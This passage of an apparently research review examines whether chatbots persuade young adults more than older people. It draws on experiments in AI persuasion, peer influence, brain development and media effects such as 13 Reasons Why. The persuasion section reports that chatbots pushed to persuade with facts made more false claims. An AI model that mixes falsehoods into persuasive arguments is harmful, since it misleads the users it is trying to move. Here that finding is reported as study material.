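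Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The conversations were about one and a half times as persuasive as the messages. A message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 percentage points, while a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by about 9. For the larger model GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This is close to the third that Lin and colleagues found in the United States, so the effect of a single conversation can evidently last for weeks. Neither result shows whether the effect fades more slowly in young people.

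A newer study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven models from late 2025 in two American experiments with 19,145 people. In the earlier experiment, chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a 30-to-60-second campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots because they wrote a median of 614 words per conversation and so had time to make more arguments than the video.

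These figures look far larger than those in the other studies partly because Chen and colleagues measured something different. They counted the share of people who supported a policy at all, so someone who moved only from neutral to mild support counted in full. On a 0 to 100 scale, the same person might have moved by only 10 or 20 points. Chen and colleagues' 20 points therefore doesn't show twice as much persuasion as Lin and colleagues' 10.

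Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compare age groups in their main results. But both show how much persuasion depends on the chatbot, which helps to answer whether one standard for everyone would work as well as a separate one for young adults. In Chen and colleagues' test of chatbots arguing about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 16.7% of people, compared with 10.7% for Grok 4. Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that its developer had trained differently. A developer that wanted to protect young users from persuasion could change the model for everyone, and that might easily make more difference than a modest age effect would.

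A single rule on accuracy could also serve all ages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But chatbots given that instruction also made more false claims. 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A rule requiring accuracy might therefore do little to stop chatbots from persuading people, but it would protect both younger and older adults from false beliefs.

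Chen and colleagues did not find that instructing models to use information made them more persuasive overall. The instruction made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 to 11 points. A rule against one technique could therefore have opposite effects on different products.

### Arguments tailored to the user

A common worry about young adults is that a chatbot will work out what kind of person it is talking to and choose arguments to match. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They gave some chatbots the participant's initial attitude and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations accompanied by nine further pieces of information, including age, gender and political party. They also trained a separate model to use all of this information to select the reply most likely to persuade each person.

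In the British experiments, personalisation raised the average effect by only 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), from a baseline of 8.5. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. In Poland, Lin and colleagues forbade some chatbots to tailor their arguments. The effect fell by 1.6 points, but this estimate is much less precise than the British one. Its interval ran from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 2.9, so the Polish experiment alone could not rule out a substantial benefit from tailoring.

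If personalisation adds so little, forbidding chatbots to use a person's age when choosing political arguments would prevent very little persuasion. But some age groups could still be easier to persuade than others. If every argument moved 20-year-olds by 12 points and 60-year-olds by 6, age would matter a lot, but knowing it would not help a chatbot choose an argument, because the best one would be the same for both groups. Personalisation helps only if different arguments work on different people. The experiments suggest that this is uncommon in politics, but they provide little evidence on whether some people are easier to persuade in general.

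The tests also used only a few facts about each person and a conversation lasting minutes. A chatbot that remembers a year of someone's quarrels and disappointments has far more information to use, so the extra 0.43 points may not be the most it could achieve.

### Advertising and the case for small differences

Research on political advertising gives some reason to expect only small differences between groups. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. About 34,000 people watched one or two of 49 campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement, and then rated the candidates. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points.

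Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these small averages concealed large effects on particular people, though many researchers had suspected they did. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, and people in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere. Who had paid for the advertisement and whether it attacked or praised a candidate also made little difference.

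The work of Coppock and colleagues is a reason for caution about results like the Polish one. Only a few of their 59 experiments produced large, statistically significant effects on candidates' ratings, and in some of those the advertisements backfired. They point out that if journals had published only those few, theorists could have invented reasons why advertisements worked in certain weeks and backfired in others. Across all 59, the differences look mostly like chance. To check an age effect found in one country's election, researchers would likewise need to repeat the experiment several times and publish every result.

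Coppock and colleagues did not test whether effects varied with age. They used age only as a control variable, to make their other estimates more precise. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly, which makes a large age difference somewhat less likely, but this evidence is indirect.

Their conclusion also may not apply to chatbots, because differences between groups that hardly matter for advertisements could matter a good deal for conversations. They are right that the differences are small in absolute terms. But they estimate that the true effects on candidates' ratings varied across subgroups and advertisements with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about three times the average effect. If an advertisement moves people by 0.05 points, a group that responds three times as strongly moves by only 0.15. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points, a group that responds just one and a half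 times as strongly moves by 15.

### How many young adults an experiment needs

Most of these experiments could not have detected a modest age difference even if researchers had tested for one. For example, the Canadian study's published results imply that final answers had a standard deviation of about 18 points among people with the same initial preference. When half of a group talks to each chatbot, the standard error of the estimated effect (how much it would vary by chance from sample to sample) is about 2 × 18 divided by the square root of the number of people in the group.

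Suppose that 10% of the 766 Canadians who met the standard chatbots were under 26. The standard errors are then:

- under 26 (77 people): 36 / √77 = 4.1 points
- 26 and over (689 people): 36 / √689 = 1.4 points
- difference between the two effects: √(4.1² + 1.4²) = 4.3 points

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For that, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is 12 points here. If the chatbots moved older people by 10 points, they would have to move the under-26s by 22 points for the study to detect the difference reliably.

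If young adults really moved by 13 points and everyone else by 10, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in ten. Most researchers would report that age made no significant difference, and many readers would take this to mean that age made no difference. The few studies that did find a significant difference would greatly overestimate the real 3-point difference, because an estimate would have to be about 8.5 points or more to be significant.

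The table shows how many participants an experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting differences of various sizes, on the same assumptions.

| Real difference between age groups | Total needed if 10% are under 26 | Number under 26 | Total needed if half are under 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12,500 | 1,250 | 4,500 |
| 5 points | 4,500 | 450 | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 1,100 | 110 | 400 |

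By comparison, about 100 people are enough to detect an average effect of 10 points.

A larger sample does not always solve the problem. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and their answers varied less, so its estimates were more precise. But if 10% of them were under 26, it could reliably detect only an age difference of about 4 points or more, which is larger than the average effect of 2.9. To produce a difference that large, the chatbots would have had to move young adults more than twice as far as everyone else.

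Recruiting more young people would require far fewer extra participants than recruiting more people of every age. Making half of the sample under 26 cuts the total needed by almost two-thirds, as the table shows. Narrower comparison groups would also help. Comparing people aged 18 to 25 with everyone older puts 27-year-olds in the same group as 70-year-olds, so a gradual decline in persuadability over a lifetime could look like a change at 26. An experiment with equal numbers aged 18 to 25, 26 to 35 and 36 to 50 could distinguish the two, though it would need more people than the table suggests because neighbouring groups probably differ less.

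Existing data may already answer part of this question. Lin and colleagues have made their quantitative data public, so anyone can calculate the effect on Poles under 26, although the result will be imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are more promising. The researchers recorded at least some participants' ages, because they used age for personalisation. If a tenth of their sample was under 26 and answers varied about as much as in Canada, the experiments could detect a difference of between 1 and 2 points in the effect on younger and older participants.

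## How far peers influence people after 18

Psychologists who study peer influence have compared age groups much more often than researchers who test chatbots have. Peers are people of similar age or standing, such as friends and classmates. Their influence matters here because a chatbot can tell a 20-year-old what most people her age do, or talk like a friend. People conform partly because they think others may be right (informational influence) and partly because they want to be accepted (normative influence). Most studies find that adolescents conform more than adults, but the findings differ on how much of this gap remains after 18.

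### What young adults report about themselves

*Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (Steinberg and Monahan, 2007) combined data on 3,676 Americans aged 10 to 30, more than half of them from two samples of people in trouble with the law. Participants read ten pairs of statements, including one that contrasted people whose friends can easily change their minds with people whose friends find it hard. For each pair, they chose the description that fitted them better and said whether it was "really true" or "sort of true" of them. This gave a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more resistance. Earlier questionnaires had asked about pressure to steal or cheat, so they partly measured how willing people were to do those things without pressure.

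| Age | People | Average resistance score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 360 | 2.91 |
| 16 | 664 | 3.02 |
| 18 | 241 | 3.23 |
| 20 | 114 | 3.32 |
| 21–22 | 196 | 3.23 |
| 23–30 | 324 | 3.32 |

The average score for resistance to peer influence rose by 0.32 points between 14 and 18, but the oldest group, aged 23 to 30, scored only 0.09 points higher than the 18-year-olds. That gap is small compared with the differences between people of the same age. If scores follow a bell curve, about 43% of 18-year-olds reported more resistance than the oldest group's average. Steinberg and Monahan also followed 1,354 young offenders for three years and found that their resistance grew little after 20. They concluded that people in emerging adulthood are as mature as 30-year-olds in this respect, and called claims of prolonged immaturity at this age unproven.

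The study is good evidence against a large change after 18, but it could have missed a small one. It compared 12 age groups, which makes 66 possible pairs, and corrected for the number of comparisons. With that correction, the gap between 18-year-olds and the oldest group would have had to be about 0.15 points, nearly half the rise from 14 to 18, to be statistically significant. The study also cannot show whether anything changes at 25, because it put everyone from 23 to 30 in one group.

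A more serious problem is that people may not know how easily others influence them. In one sample, researchers asked adolescents about legal decisions, such as whether to confess to the police, then told them their peers advised the opposite. The correlation between resistance scores and changing one's mind was only −0.08. The scores were better at predicting aggression among young offenders with friends in their twenties. Over six months, those with below-median resistance had a 33% larger increase in aggressive behaviour than those above the median.

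*Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* (Knoll, Gaule and colleagues, 2020), a small brain-scanning study, also found a mismatch between resistance scores and behaviour. The 18 girls aged 12 to 14 conformed more than the 18 women aged 23 to 29, although the two groups had almost identical scores, at 2.94 and 2.91.

### Taking risks in front of peers

Two years before the questionnaire study, Steinberg had used a different method and found a large peer effect in young adults. In *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) randomly assigned 306 people to complete the same tasks alone or with two peers of their own age. One task was a computer game in which participants decided when to stop a car as it approached a yellow traffic light. Driving further earned more points, but the car crashed if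 the light turned red before they stopped.

| Age group | Change in risk-taking with peers present |
|---|---|
| 13–16 | about +100% |
| 18–22 | about +50% |
| 24 and over | none |

These percentages come from Steinberg and Monahan's summary of the experiment. Participants with peers also paid more attention to the benefits of risky behaviour than to its downsides. Each of the three age groups had only about 50 people with peers and 50 alone, so the true increase in young adults' risk-taking could be much smaller or larger than 50%. Later experiments on the presence of peers have had inconsistent results.

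The age at which the effect ends is also uncertain. Nobody in the experiment was 23, and the oldest group combined 24-year-olds with much older people. Averaging that group's results could easily have hidden an effect that faded gradually through the late twenties.

Both of Steinberg's findings could be correct. A 20-year-old may refuse when friends urge her to do something she dislikes, and still drive faster with them in the car because being watched is exciting. Only one of the questionnaire's ten items asked about taking more risks around other people. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so the excitement of being watched should matter less there than in a car, though it could matter more if friends use a chatbot together in a group chat.

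### Revising a risk rating

In experiments by Lisa Knoll and her colleagues, the peers were only a number on a screen. This makes the experiments a closer match for a chatbot that reports what other people think. For Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, 563 visitors to London's Science Museum rated the risk of everyday situations, such as crossing a street on a red light. The procedure was the same for each situation:

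1. The participant moved a slider between low risk (0) and high risk (10).
2. For two seconds, the screen showed a rating that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or a group of adults. A computer had in fact generated it at random.
3. The participant rated the same situation again.

Knoll and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first rating toward a rating that supposedly came from a group, as a share of the gap between the two. The last column of the table applies each result to someone who first chose 4 and then saw a group rating of 8.

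| Age | Share of the gap closed | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 12–14 | 27% | 5.1 |
| 15–18 | 18% | 4.7 |
| 19–25 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 26–59 | 7% | 4.3 |

Young adults moved more than older adults, but by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale in this example. The p-value for the difference was 0.007, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two groups were alike. But the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a low p-value by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. Correcting for all ten pairs of age groups would raise 0.007 to 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

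The team found weaker evidence for the difference when they repeated the experiment. *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* (Knoll, Leung and colleagues, 2017) reports on 590 new visitors who did a shorter version of the same task. Influence again fell between childhood and late adolescence, but people aged 19 to 25 did not differ significantly from those aged 26 to 59 (p = 0.2) or from those aged 15 to 18 (p = 0.08).

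The team then separated cases in which the group rated a situation as riskier than the participant had from cases in which the group rated it as less risky. Of the 20 resulting comparisons between age groups, 12 were significant after correction, and all 12 involved children or 12- to 14-year-olds. Young adults changed their ratings by 0.08 points more than older adults when the group saw more risk, and by 0.04 points more when it saw less. Neither difference was significant even before correction. Knoll and colleagues advised caution about their earlier finding that influence keeps falling in adulthood. Young adults changed their ratings slightly more than older adults in both experiments, so a small age difference is still the best guess, but it is too small to justify much difference in how conversational AI treats them.

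Moving towards other people's ratings can be sensible, because the average opinion of a large group is often more accurate than one person's. Someone who closes only 7% of the gap may therefore be too stubborn. Knoll and colleagues suggest that older participants may have been more confident because they had encountered these situations more often.

Young adults in both experiments also moved their ratings further towards those of "adults" than those of "teenagers". A chatbot with a teenage persona might therefore have less influence on a 21-year-old's view of a risk than one that cited adults.

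### Helpfulness, money and culture

Peers can also encourage good behaviour. Foulkes, Leung and colleagues (2018), in *Age differences in the prosocial influence effect*, used almost the same method with 755 people, but asked how likely they were to do something helpful, such as raising money for charity. The ratings they saw influenced all three groups aged 18 and under. Neither people aged 19 to 25 nor those aged 26 to 59 showed a significant effect. The older adults were influenced significantly less than the 15- to 18-year-olds, but the young adults did not differ significantly from either group, so the experiment does not show a clear age at which influence stops.

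*Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence* (Ahmed, Foulkes and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 520 people aged 11 to 18 rated helpful and harmful acts, such as helping a classmate or making fun of one. Susceptibility to both good and bad influences declined with age. This suggests that adolescents become harder to influence in general, rather than just better at resisting bad influences, but nobody over 18 took part.

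The adults in Foulkes and colleagues' experiment may have resisted only because nothing was at stake. *Prosocial Influence and Opportunistic Conformity in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Chierchia, Piera Pi-Sunyer and Blakemore, 2020) reports an experiment in which 220 people decided how to split real money between themselves and various charities. They then saw what others had supposedly given, and decided again. The table shows the chance, calculated from the published model, that a typical participant moved towards a donation attributed to a group of teenagers.

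| Age | Teenagers had given more | Teenagers had given less |
|---|---|---|
| 11–14 | 44% | 43% |
| 15–18 | 29% | 29% |
| 23–35 | 21% | 36% |

In an experiment on donations, adults were harder to influence than young adolescents when conforming cost them money, but the difference was much smaller when it saved them money. Adults who seem independent may therefore be quite willing to follow an example that suits them. People also followed other people's donations more often than a computer's, which is relevant to whether people conform to machines. The experiment included nobody aged 19 to 22, so it leaves out much of young adulthood.

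Most of this research took place in Britain and the United States, and the age pattern may differ elsewhere. *Cultural Values Influence the Developmental Trajectory of Resistance to Social Influence* (Pei, Kranzler and Falk, 2024) used both questionnaires and behavioural tests. In its American samples, resistance rose from adolescence into adulthood, as Steinberg and Monahan had found. In its Chinese samples, resistance was lowest at around age 20 and higher before and after. This is the strongest evidence that young adults can be especially susceptible to peers, and it suggests that the right age for a protective rule might differ between countries.

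### Where the age of 25 came from

Many people believe that young adults are easily influenced because the brain does not mature until age 25. The idea came from brain-scanning research in the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers who scanned the same children repeatedly found that grey matter in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, thins during adolescence. The prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, was among the last regions to change.

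Scientific articles then began to give the mid-twenties as the age at which the prefrontal cortex stops developing. One example is MacLean (2014), which links late prefrontal development to risky behaviour, especially when young people are with peers and emotions run high. It cites a 2004 paper by Nitin Gogtay and colleagues and a 2008 paper by Beatriz Luna and colleagues. But Gogtay and colleagues scanned only 13 people, none older than 21. Their scans could show that the prefrontal cortex was still changing at the end of adolescence, but could not show when it stopped. Popular accounts later turned "the mid-twenties" into 25.

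Brains keep changing throughout life, so the age of maturity depends on what researchers measure and what they count as mature.

| Measure | Ages studied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in calm conditions | 10–30 | Adult level at about 16 |
| Executive function | 8–35 | Adult level at 18–20 |
| Sensation seeking | 10–30 | Peak at 19 |
| Self-regulation | 10–30 | Levels off at 23–26 |
| Brain network organisation | 0–90 | Turning points at about 9, 32, 66 and 83 |

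*Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* tested 5,227 people in 11 countries. It distinguishes the ability to think logically from psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself when something is emotional, exciting or risky. Psychosocial maturity reached adult levels only after 18.

Executive function includes abilities such as holding information in mind and suppressing automatic responses. In 2023, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens, Luna and colleagues published an analysis of four datasets covering over 10,000 people and nearly two dozen laboratory measures, according to Neuroscience News. Performance improved quickly from about age 10 to 15, then more slowly, reaching adult levels by 18 to 20. So one of the researchers cited for the mid-twenties figure later found that these abilities matured several years earlier. But Luna pointed out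 that other abilities, such as controlling emotions, can also change with age.

Sensation seeking is the desire for new and exciting experiences. *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking and immature self-regulation*, a 2018 article by Steinberg and colleagues, reports results on both traits and also covered 11 countries. Its finding that self-regulation levels off between 23 and 26 is probably the best support for the popular claim. On this evidence, sensation seeking peaks at about 19, while self-regulation is still improving. This may help explain the peak in binge drinking and drunk driving that Arnett described.

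The turning points come from a 2025 study by Alexa Mousley and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*. They used scans of about 3,800 people to map connections between brain regions, and measured properties such as how efficiently the whole network was connected. At a turning point, these measures start to change in a different direction. The study identified a period from 9 to 32, which led to headlines claiming that adolescence lasts until 32, but a change in the trend of a network measure doesn't show that 31-year-olds think or behave like teenagers. Anyone basing a chatbot rule on brain development would have to explain why the limit should be 25 rather than 20 or 32, and why the later turning points don't also justify rules for people over 66.

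### Calm and emotional decisions

A 20-year-old who reasons well when calm may do worse when frightened or upset. In *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?*, Cohen, Breiner, Steinberg and colleagues (2016) tested this with 110 people aged 13 to 25. Participants saw a rapid series of faces and had to press a button for one expression but hold back for another. Pressing at the wrong time indicates less self-control (Association for Psychological Science, *Deficit or Development?*).

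To create longer-lasting emotion, the researchers told participants at some points that they might hear an unpleasant noise, and at others that they might win money. When expecting the noise, people aged 18 to 21 performed worse than those aged 22 to 25. This suggests that self-control under negative emotion is still developing at 18. It doesn't support a boundary at 25, because the difference appeared at about 21 and nobody older than 25 took part. The exact age is also very uncertain, because the study had only 110 people in three age groups.

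If the result holds outside the laboratory, a 19-year-old who asks a chatbot at 2 a.m. whether to send her ex-boyfriend an angry message may need more help than she would the next day. A 45-year-old in the same state may need help too. A chatbot could respond to signs of distress in users of any age, for example by suggesting they wait until morning.

### Why a brain scan does not show what a chatbot can do

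Brain scans alone cannot show that chatbots influence young adults more than older adults. Researchers would also have to show that a difference in the prefrontal cortex weakens some ability, and that people with less of that ability are easier for a chatbot to influence. They can't safely assume either one. In Steinberg and Monahan's study, for example, reported resistance to peers hardly changed after 18, although the frontal lobes were still developing at those ages.

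The ability also has to be relevant to the conversation. Cohen and colleagues measured whether people could stop themselves, within a fraction of a second, from pressing a button. A person deciding whether to believe a chatbot's argument about taxes can take several minutes, and mostly needs knowledge and the ability to reason. Facts appeared to produce most of the persuasion in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, and by about 16, people can reason as well as adults. Self-control probably matters more when a chatbot encourages an immediate purchase or makes a lonely user feel guilty about leaving.

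Age differences in conformity do not always come with matching differences in brain activity. In Knoll and colleagues' 2020 scanning study, disagreement with the supposed group raised activity in the same frontal regions in both girls and women, but the girls changed their ratings more. From the scans alone, one might have predicted that girls and women would conform equally.

Researchers can roughly estimate someone's age from the connections in their brain, but Inside Science reported that the estimates come out too low when the person feels strong emotion. Experience also changes the brain, so brain differences between students and 30-year-olds may partly reflect years of work, rent and relationships.

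## Whether films, series and social media set norms for young adults

Films, series and social media show people far more lives than they could see among their own friends. A student whose friends all still live with their parents can watch a dozen fictional people her age share flats, change jobs and cheat on their partners. Norm modelling means learning what is normal or approved by watching how real or fictional people behave and are treated. If young adults learn norms this way more readily than older people do, a chatbot that plays a character might also influence them more.

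### How viewers learn from characters

Social cognitive theory, which the psychologist Albert Bandura developed from the 1960s onwards, is the standard account of how people learn norms from models, meaning anyone whose behaviour they observe. Bandura divided this learning into four processes. Suppose a 20-year-old watches a series in which a popular character ends a relationship by ignoring her boyfriend's messages.

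1. **Attention:** The viewer has to notice the behaviour. People pay more attention to characters who are attractive, successful or similar to themselves.
2. **Retention:** She has to remember it, perhaps for months, until she wants to end a relationship of her own.
3. **Reproduction:** She has to be able to do it. Ignoring messages takes no skill, but talking one's way into a job does.
4. **Motivation:** She has to expect it to turn out well. If the character's friends cheer her on and nothing bad follows, the viewer may expect the same.

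Bandura showed in a 1965 experiment that people can learn a behaviour without being motivated to copy it. Nursery-school children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished imitated him less than the others. But when the experimenter offered the children rewards for imitating the adult, the difference disappeared, so those who had seen the punishment had learned just as much. A study that records only what viewers do soon afterwards can therefore miss things they have learned and may use later.

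Age could affect any of the four processes, but the theory gives no reason to expect a change at 25. For example, a 50-year-old who starts dating again after a divorce has as much reason as a student to watch how television characters date.

Viewers can learn two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what people think others do, and an injunctive norm is what they think others approve of. A series in which most characters get drunk every night conveys a descriptive norm, and if they also tease the one who stays sober, it conveys an injunctive norm too. The two can conflict, as when most students drink heavily but few admire it. Some researchers add direct pressure from peers as a separate influence. A meta-analysis of 58 studies, reported by PsyPost, found that adolescents were more sexually active if they thought their peers were sexually active or approved of it, and if they felt pressure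 from them. The link may also arise because sexually active teenagers choose similar friends or assume that others are like them.

### Age as one moderator among several

Media researchers Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter proposed the widely used differential susceptibility model in 2013 to explain why the same film affects some viewers and not others. The factors that moderate a film's effect are dispositional, such as temperament, gender and existing beliefs; developmental, such as age and maturity; and social, such as family, friends and culture. In this model, a 20-year-old whose friends disapprove of gambling might respond less to a glamorous film about poker than a 45-year-old whose friends play every week.

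The same characteristics affect what people choose to watch. A lonely student may pick a series about close friendships and also be more affected by it. If researchers find that its viewers are lonelier than other people, they can't tell how much of the difference the series caused. Experiments, and events that expose many people at once, are therefore more informative than surveys of what people watch.

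Young adults differ in how well they tell true information from false. *Understanding Susceptibility to Misinformation In Young Adulthood* (Snijders, Simpson-Kent and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,980 people aged 18 to 34. Those who used social media more, or who were easily impressed by profound-sounding nonsense, did worse, while those with more education and more open-minded thinking did better. Nobody over 34 took part, so the study can't show whether young adults are worse at this than older people.

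Writers on the subject sometimes assume that young people have poor judgement. Gwon and Jeong (2018), in *Concept analysis of impressionability among adolescents and young adults*, reviewed 17 publications and listed being "incapable of reasonable judgement" as a defining feature of impressionable youth. That feature came from only one publication, a study of school nurses' views on vaccinating girls aged 12 and 13, so it can't support a claim about 22-year-olds.

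### What drama can change

*The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco, 2019) reports a randomised trial with about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 in urban Nigeria. Some watched MTV Shuga, a drama about young people's relationships that includes storylines about HIV, and others watched an unrelated series. Eight months later, those who had watched MTV Shuga were twice as likely to get tested for HIV. They also knew more about the virus, and sexually transmitted infections were less common among the women. The effects were stronger in viewers who said they had been more involved in the story.

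Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether the series worked by informing viewers or by changing their beliefs about what others thought. They gave some viewers extra messages about social norms and varied who people watched with. Neither change made a significant difference, and the researchers concluded that information had probably mattered more than conformity. The trial is good evidence that drama can change what young adults do, but weaker evidence that it does so by setting norms. It included no older adults, who might have learned just as much from the series.

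*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared how Brazilian soap operas affected women of different ages. It used the fact that Globo, the network that made most of these soap operas, reached different areas at different times. Globo's soap operas portrayed small families, and women in areas that received the network had significantly fewer children. The effect was largest among poorer women and those in the middle and late years of fertility, rather than the youngest, which suggests that women who already had children were deciding to stop. A 20-year-old without children does not yet face that decision. As with some of the attitudes that Kiley and Vaisey studied, people seem to respond most when they have a decision to make, and that can happen well after 25.

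Research on sex in the media suggests that some effects weaken before or during young adulthood. *Contributions of Mainstream Sexual Media Exposure to Sexual Attitudes, Perceived Peer Norms* (Coyne, Ward and colleagues, 2019) combined 59 studies of films, programmes and other media with sexual but non-explicit content. People who saw more of it had slightly more permissive attitudes, were slightly more sexually active, and differed in related ways, including what they thought their peers did. These associations were stronger in adolescents than in emerging adults, which supports treating a 15-year-old differently from a 20-year-old. The analysis didn't compare emerging adults with older adults, so it can't show whether a 20-year-old should be treated differently from a 40-year-old.

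### Suicides after "13 Reasons Why"

Most of these studies include only young people or lack a comparison group of the right age. The research on "13 Reasons Why" is unusually useful because it draws on death records, which cover people of all ages. Netflix released the whole first season on 31 March 2017. The series follows a teenage girl who leaves tapes blaming other people for her suicide, and it originally showed her death in graphic detail. Researchers call a rise in suicides after a story about suicide the Werther effect, named after a novel by Goethe. They call a fall the Papageno effect, named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. A fall might follow a story that shows someone getting through a crisis.

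Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, compared suicide rates in three US age groups before and after the series was released. They adjusted for the time of year and for the existing rise in rates.

| Age | Change in suicide rate, April 2017 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | +29% | +9% to +53% |
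| 18–29 | +7% | −2% to +18% |
| 30–64 | +3% | −5% to +12% |

Only the rise among 10- to 17-year-olds was statistically significant. Bridge and colleagues had expected an effect among emerging adults too, and took these results as a sign that the risk was greatest among children and adolescents. They may be right, but the difference between the groups is less certain than it appears in the table. If the estimates are independent, the ratio of April's suicide rate to the expected rate was 21% higher for adolescents than for people aged 18 to 29, with an interval from about 1% lower to 46% higher. The ratio for people aged 18 to 29 was only 4% higher than for those aged 30 to 64, with an interval from 8% lower to 18% higher. The data are therefore not good evidence that the series affected young adults more than older adults.

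They don't rule out a serious effect on young adults either. Suicide is much more common at 18 to 29 than at 10 to 17, so young adults could be less susceptible and still suffer as much harm. Roughly 700 people aged 18 to 29 died by suicide each month at the time. A 7% rise would mean about 50 extra deaths, close to the 58 that Bridge and colleagues' forecasts imply for adolescents that April.

Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used the same national records but grouped ages differently. Among people aged 10 to 19, suicides from April to June rose by 12% in males and 22% in females. They found no excess among people in their twenties or those over 30. One study counted people aged 18 and 19 as young adults and the other counted them as adolescents, so neither shows what happened at those two ages.

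Canadian results point the other way. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 studies of the series, including one from Ontario by Mark Sinyor and colleagues. In the nine months after the release, suicides there were 24% higher at ages 10 to 19 than in the previous three years, and 23% higher at ages 20 to 29. The two groups combined had only 264 deaths, and that total was only 18% above the forecast, so some of the rise was probably already under way. The study did not include anyone over 29.

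The choice of baseline can decide which age groups seem to be affected. Sinyor's team later studied emergency visits for self-harm in Ontario among people aged 10 to 45, and Guinovart and colleagues report the results against two baselines. Compared with the previous year, visits rose by 25% at ages 10 to 19, 17% at 20 to 29 and 21% at 30 to 45. Compared with a forecast, only the youngest group had excess visits. The forecast is the better baseline because it allows for existing trends, and against it the series had no detectable effect on adults aged 20 to 45.

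Romer, the main critic of this research, doubts that there was a clear effect even on adolescents. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), he objected that the rise was confined to boys, although the series was about a girl and people are more likely to imitate someone like themselves. When he removed long-term trends from the same data, suicides among boys were no higher in April than in March, when the series was available on only one day. Among girls he found a small rise in April that was not statistically significant. A trailer had come out on 1 March, but it seems unlikely to have done as much harm as thirteen episodes. According to Guinovart and colleagues, Romer's later study of people aged 10 to 29 found no effect after allowing for the time of year and longer trends.

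Romer's objections are strong, particularly for boys, but not conclusive. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also adjusted for trends, and found a larger percentage rise in girls, as the theory of imitation predicts. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* examined six studies that used deaths as their outcome and judged four to have major flaws. The other two, Niederkrotenthaler's from the United States and Sinyor's from Ontario, have conflicting results for people in their twenties.

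Young adults' own reports are mixed as well. Connecticut Public (2019) reported that Netflix responded to the research on deaths by citing a University of Pennsylvania survey that covered only people aged 18 to 29. Those who had watched the whole second season reported less suicidal thinking and self-harm than those who had watched none of it. But Romer, who worked on the survey, notes that viewers who stopped partway fared worse, especially if they were already vulnerable. Distressed viewers may have been more likely to stop, so the series may not have helped those who finished the season.

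Protection against this kind of harm doesn't need an age limit. The World Health Organization's guidelines advise journalists and other media professionals not to sensationalise suicide or describe methods, whoever the audience is. A chatbot could follow the same advice with every user.

### Social media at 19

Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) looked for ages at which social media use predicts lower life satisfaction in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*. They measured hours of use rather than what people saw, so the study doesn't directly test whether social media sets norms. But social media constantly shows users other people's lives, and Orben and colleagues suggest that adolescents are unusually attentive to how their peers see them.

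The main analysis used data from 17,409 people in the United Kingdom aged 10 to 21, who answered the same questions once a year for up to seven years. The statistical model estimates each person's usual level of social media use and life satisfaction, then tests whether using social media more than usual in one year predicts being less satisfied than usual the next. Comparing people with themselves in this way removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as a gloomy temperament.

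Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction for girls at ages 11 to 13, for boys at 14 and 15, and for both sexes at 19. The table shows the predicted change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, for each extra step of use, such as from less than an hour a day to between one and three hours.

| Age | Women | 95% confidence interval | Men | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
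| 18 | +0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| 19 | −0.16 | −0.25 to −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.26 to −0.07 |
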